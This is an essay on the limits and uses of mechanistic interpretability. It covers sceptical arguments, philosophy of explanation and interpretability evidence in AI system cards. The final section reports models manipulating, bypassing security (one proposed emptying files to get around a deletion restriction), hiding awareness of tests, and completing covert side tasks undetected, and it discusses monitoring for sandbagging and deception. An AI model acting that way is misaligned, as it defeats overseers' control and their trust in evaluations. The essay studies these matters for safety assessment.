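In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the explanations researchers want exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation worked, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

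Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression removes edge cases, where the risks often are. They cite disappointing results, including a 2023 effort in which DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out one task. The parts the researchers found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument is strongest against a short explanation of a whole language model. Like the theorems on Kolmogorov complexity, and for the same reasons, it doesn't prove that no such explanation exists. It is weak against explanations of one behaviour. Some small transformers have reduced to programs of a few lines, at least approximately.

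Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped develop. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. But a direction that represents honesty is also a very compressed description of a model, so anyone who uses it still has to test for edge cases it can miss, just as a circuit can.

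Hendrycks and Hiscott say the practical benefits of interpretability are roughly nonexistent. Potts (2025) disagrees with that kind of verdict in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and lists counterexamples. In 2013, a method for visualising image classifiers helped its inventors build a better classifier, and the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns later led to improved designs for language models. The researchers in each case needed only a partial explanation, so these cases show that interpretability can be useful but not that exact explanations are possible.

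### How much detail makes a good explanation

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should examine its assumptions and ways of explaining, as well as its models. One such assumption is that more detailed explanations are better.

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who work on explanation in neuroscience, reject that assumption in its simple form. They hold that more relevant detail makes an explanation better, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast in the question. For example, a mechanism that raises the scores of single and double quotation marks equally is relevant to why a model chose a quotation mark instead of a comma, but not to why it chose a double quotation mark instead of a single one.

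On this view, an explanation is complete if it includes everything relevant to the contrast and nothing else, so it can be complete without describing the whole network. In interpretability, the readout determines the contrast, so changing the readout changes which details count as missing.

Other philosophers go further and defend idealisation, the deliberate use of false assumptions. A standard explanation of why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure assumes that the molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but Michael Strevens argues that the false assumption improves the explanation, because readers learn from it that collisions make no difference to this relationship. Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods".

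Interpretability researchers idealise too, as Huang and colleagues did when they treated the factor in layer normalisation as fixed. This was reasonable for models whose answers barely changed as a result, but for the others it removed part of what needed explaining.

This defence of idealisation works for existence claims and most debugging, but it can't support a claim that a model has no concealed mechanism. A researcher may leave out the remainder only if it makes no difference, and here that is the point in dispute.

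Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what makes an explanation mechanistic in the first place. Their definition has four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, not the wider system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, instead of being only a helpful story.
- It traces a chain of causes, step by step, from the input to the output.
- It makes predictions that a test could prove false.

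An explanation can meet all four conditions even if it is somewhat inaccurate and not global. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly would not meet them, because it does not trace a chain of causes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to choose between explanations. Bayesians judge an explanation by how well it predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Thomas Kuhn's criteria were accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. David Deutsch looks for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would spoil them. Philosophers in the fourth tradition value explanations that appeal to general laws.

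Exactness is extreme accuracy, and covering every input is extreme scope. The full list of a model's weights has both, but it isn't simple. Deutsch's criterion helps with the problem of arbitrary maps. If a researcher can swap one algorithm for another, adjust the map and still pass every test, the details of the explanation made no difference to whether it passed. The criteria can also conflict, and philosophy provides no rule for weighing them against each other, so how much accuracy to give up for a simpler account has to depend on the intended use.

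### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Developers already have to make such decisions before they release a model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report on new models' abilities and safety tests, include a growing amount of evidence from inside the models, though all of it is partial.

In February, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). It called them "practical tools for investigating model behavior", a modest claim that is consistent with the methods' known errors.

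By April, Anthropic was using such tools on a large scale. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, it monitored activations on transcripts from the model's training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the card, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%. This uncovered cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, the model proposed emptying some files to get around a restriction on deleting them, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

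This is a good use of an incomplete method, because a person can read each flagged transcript and see what the model did. The label is only a guess about what the feature represents, so it is less certain than the transcript. Because of the 1% cut-off, an unflagged transcript may still be harmful. According to the summary, one of Anthropic's methods may invent things, but Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it appears consistently at many positions in a text. That would be strong evidence if the errors at different positions were independent, but the method could make the same mistake at each one.

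In June, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses "indicate" that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its actions broke the rules. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would miss those cases, so even a rough internal signal adds information.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) discusses the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". It uses this analysis to check the behavioural tests and doesn't rest its overall judgement on it alone. It also reports that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-term strategic deception, which is a weaker claim than that there were none.

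Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of behavioural evidence from a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model's awareness of being tested matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for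 Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that recognises a test might act more cautiously, or it might take a fictional scenario less seriously and act worse. The 43% figure therefore can't tell a reader whether to trust the audit's other results more or less. Finding out would take an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppress the awareness and compare the model's choices with and without it.
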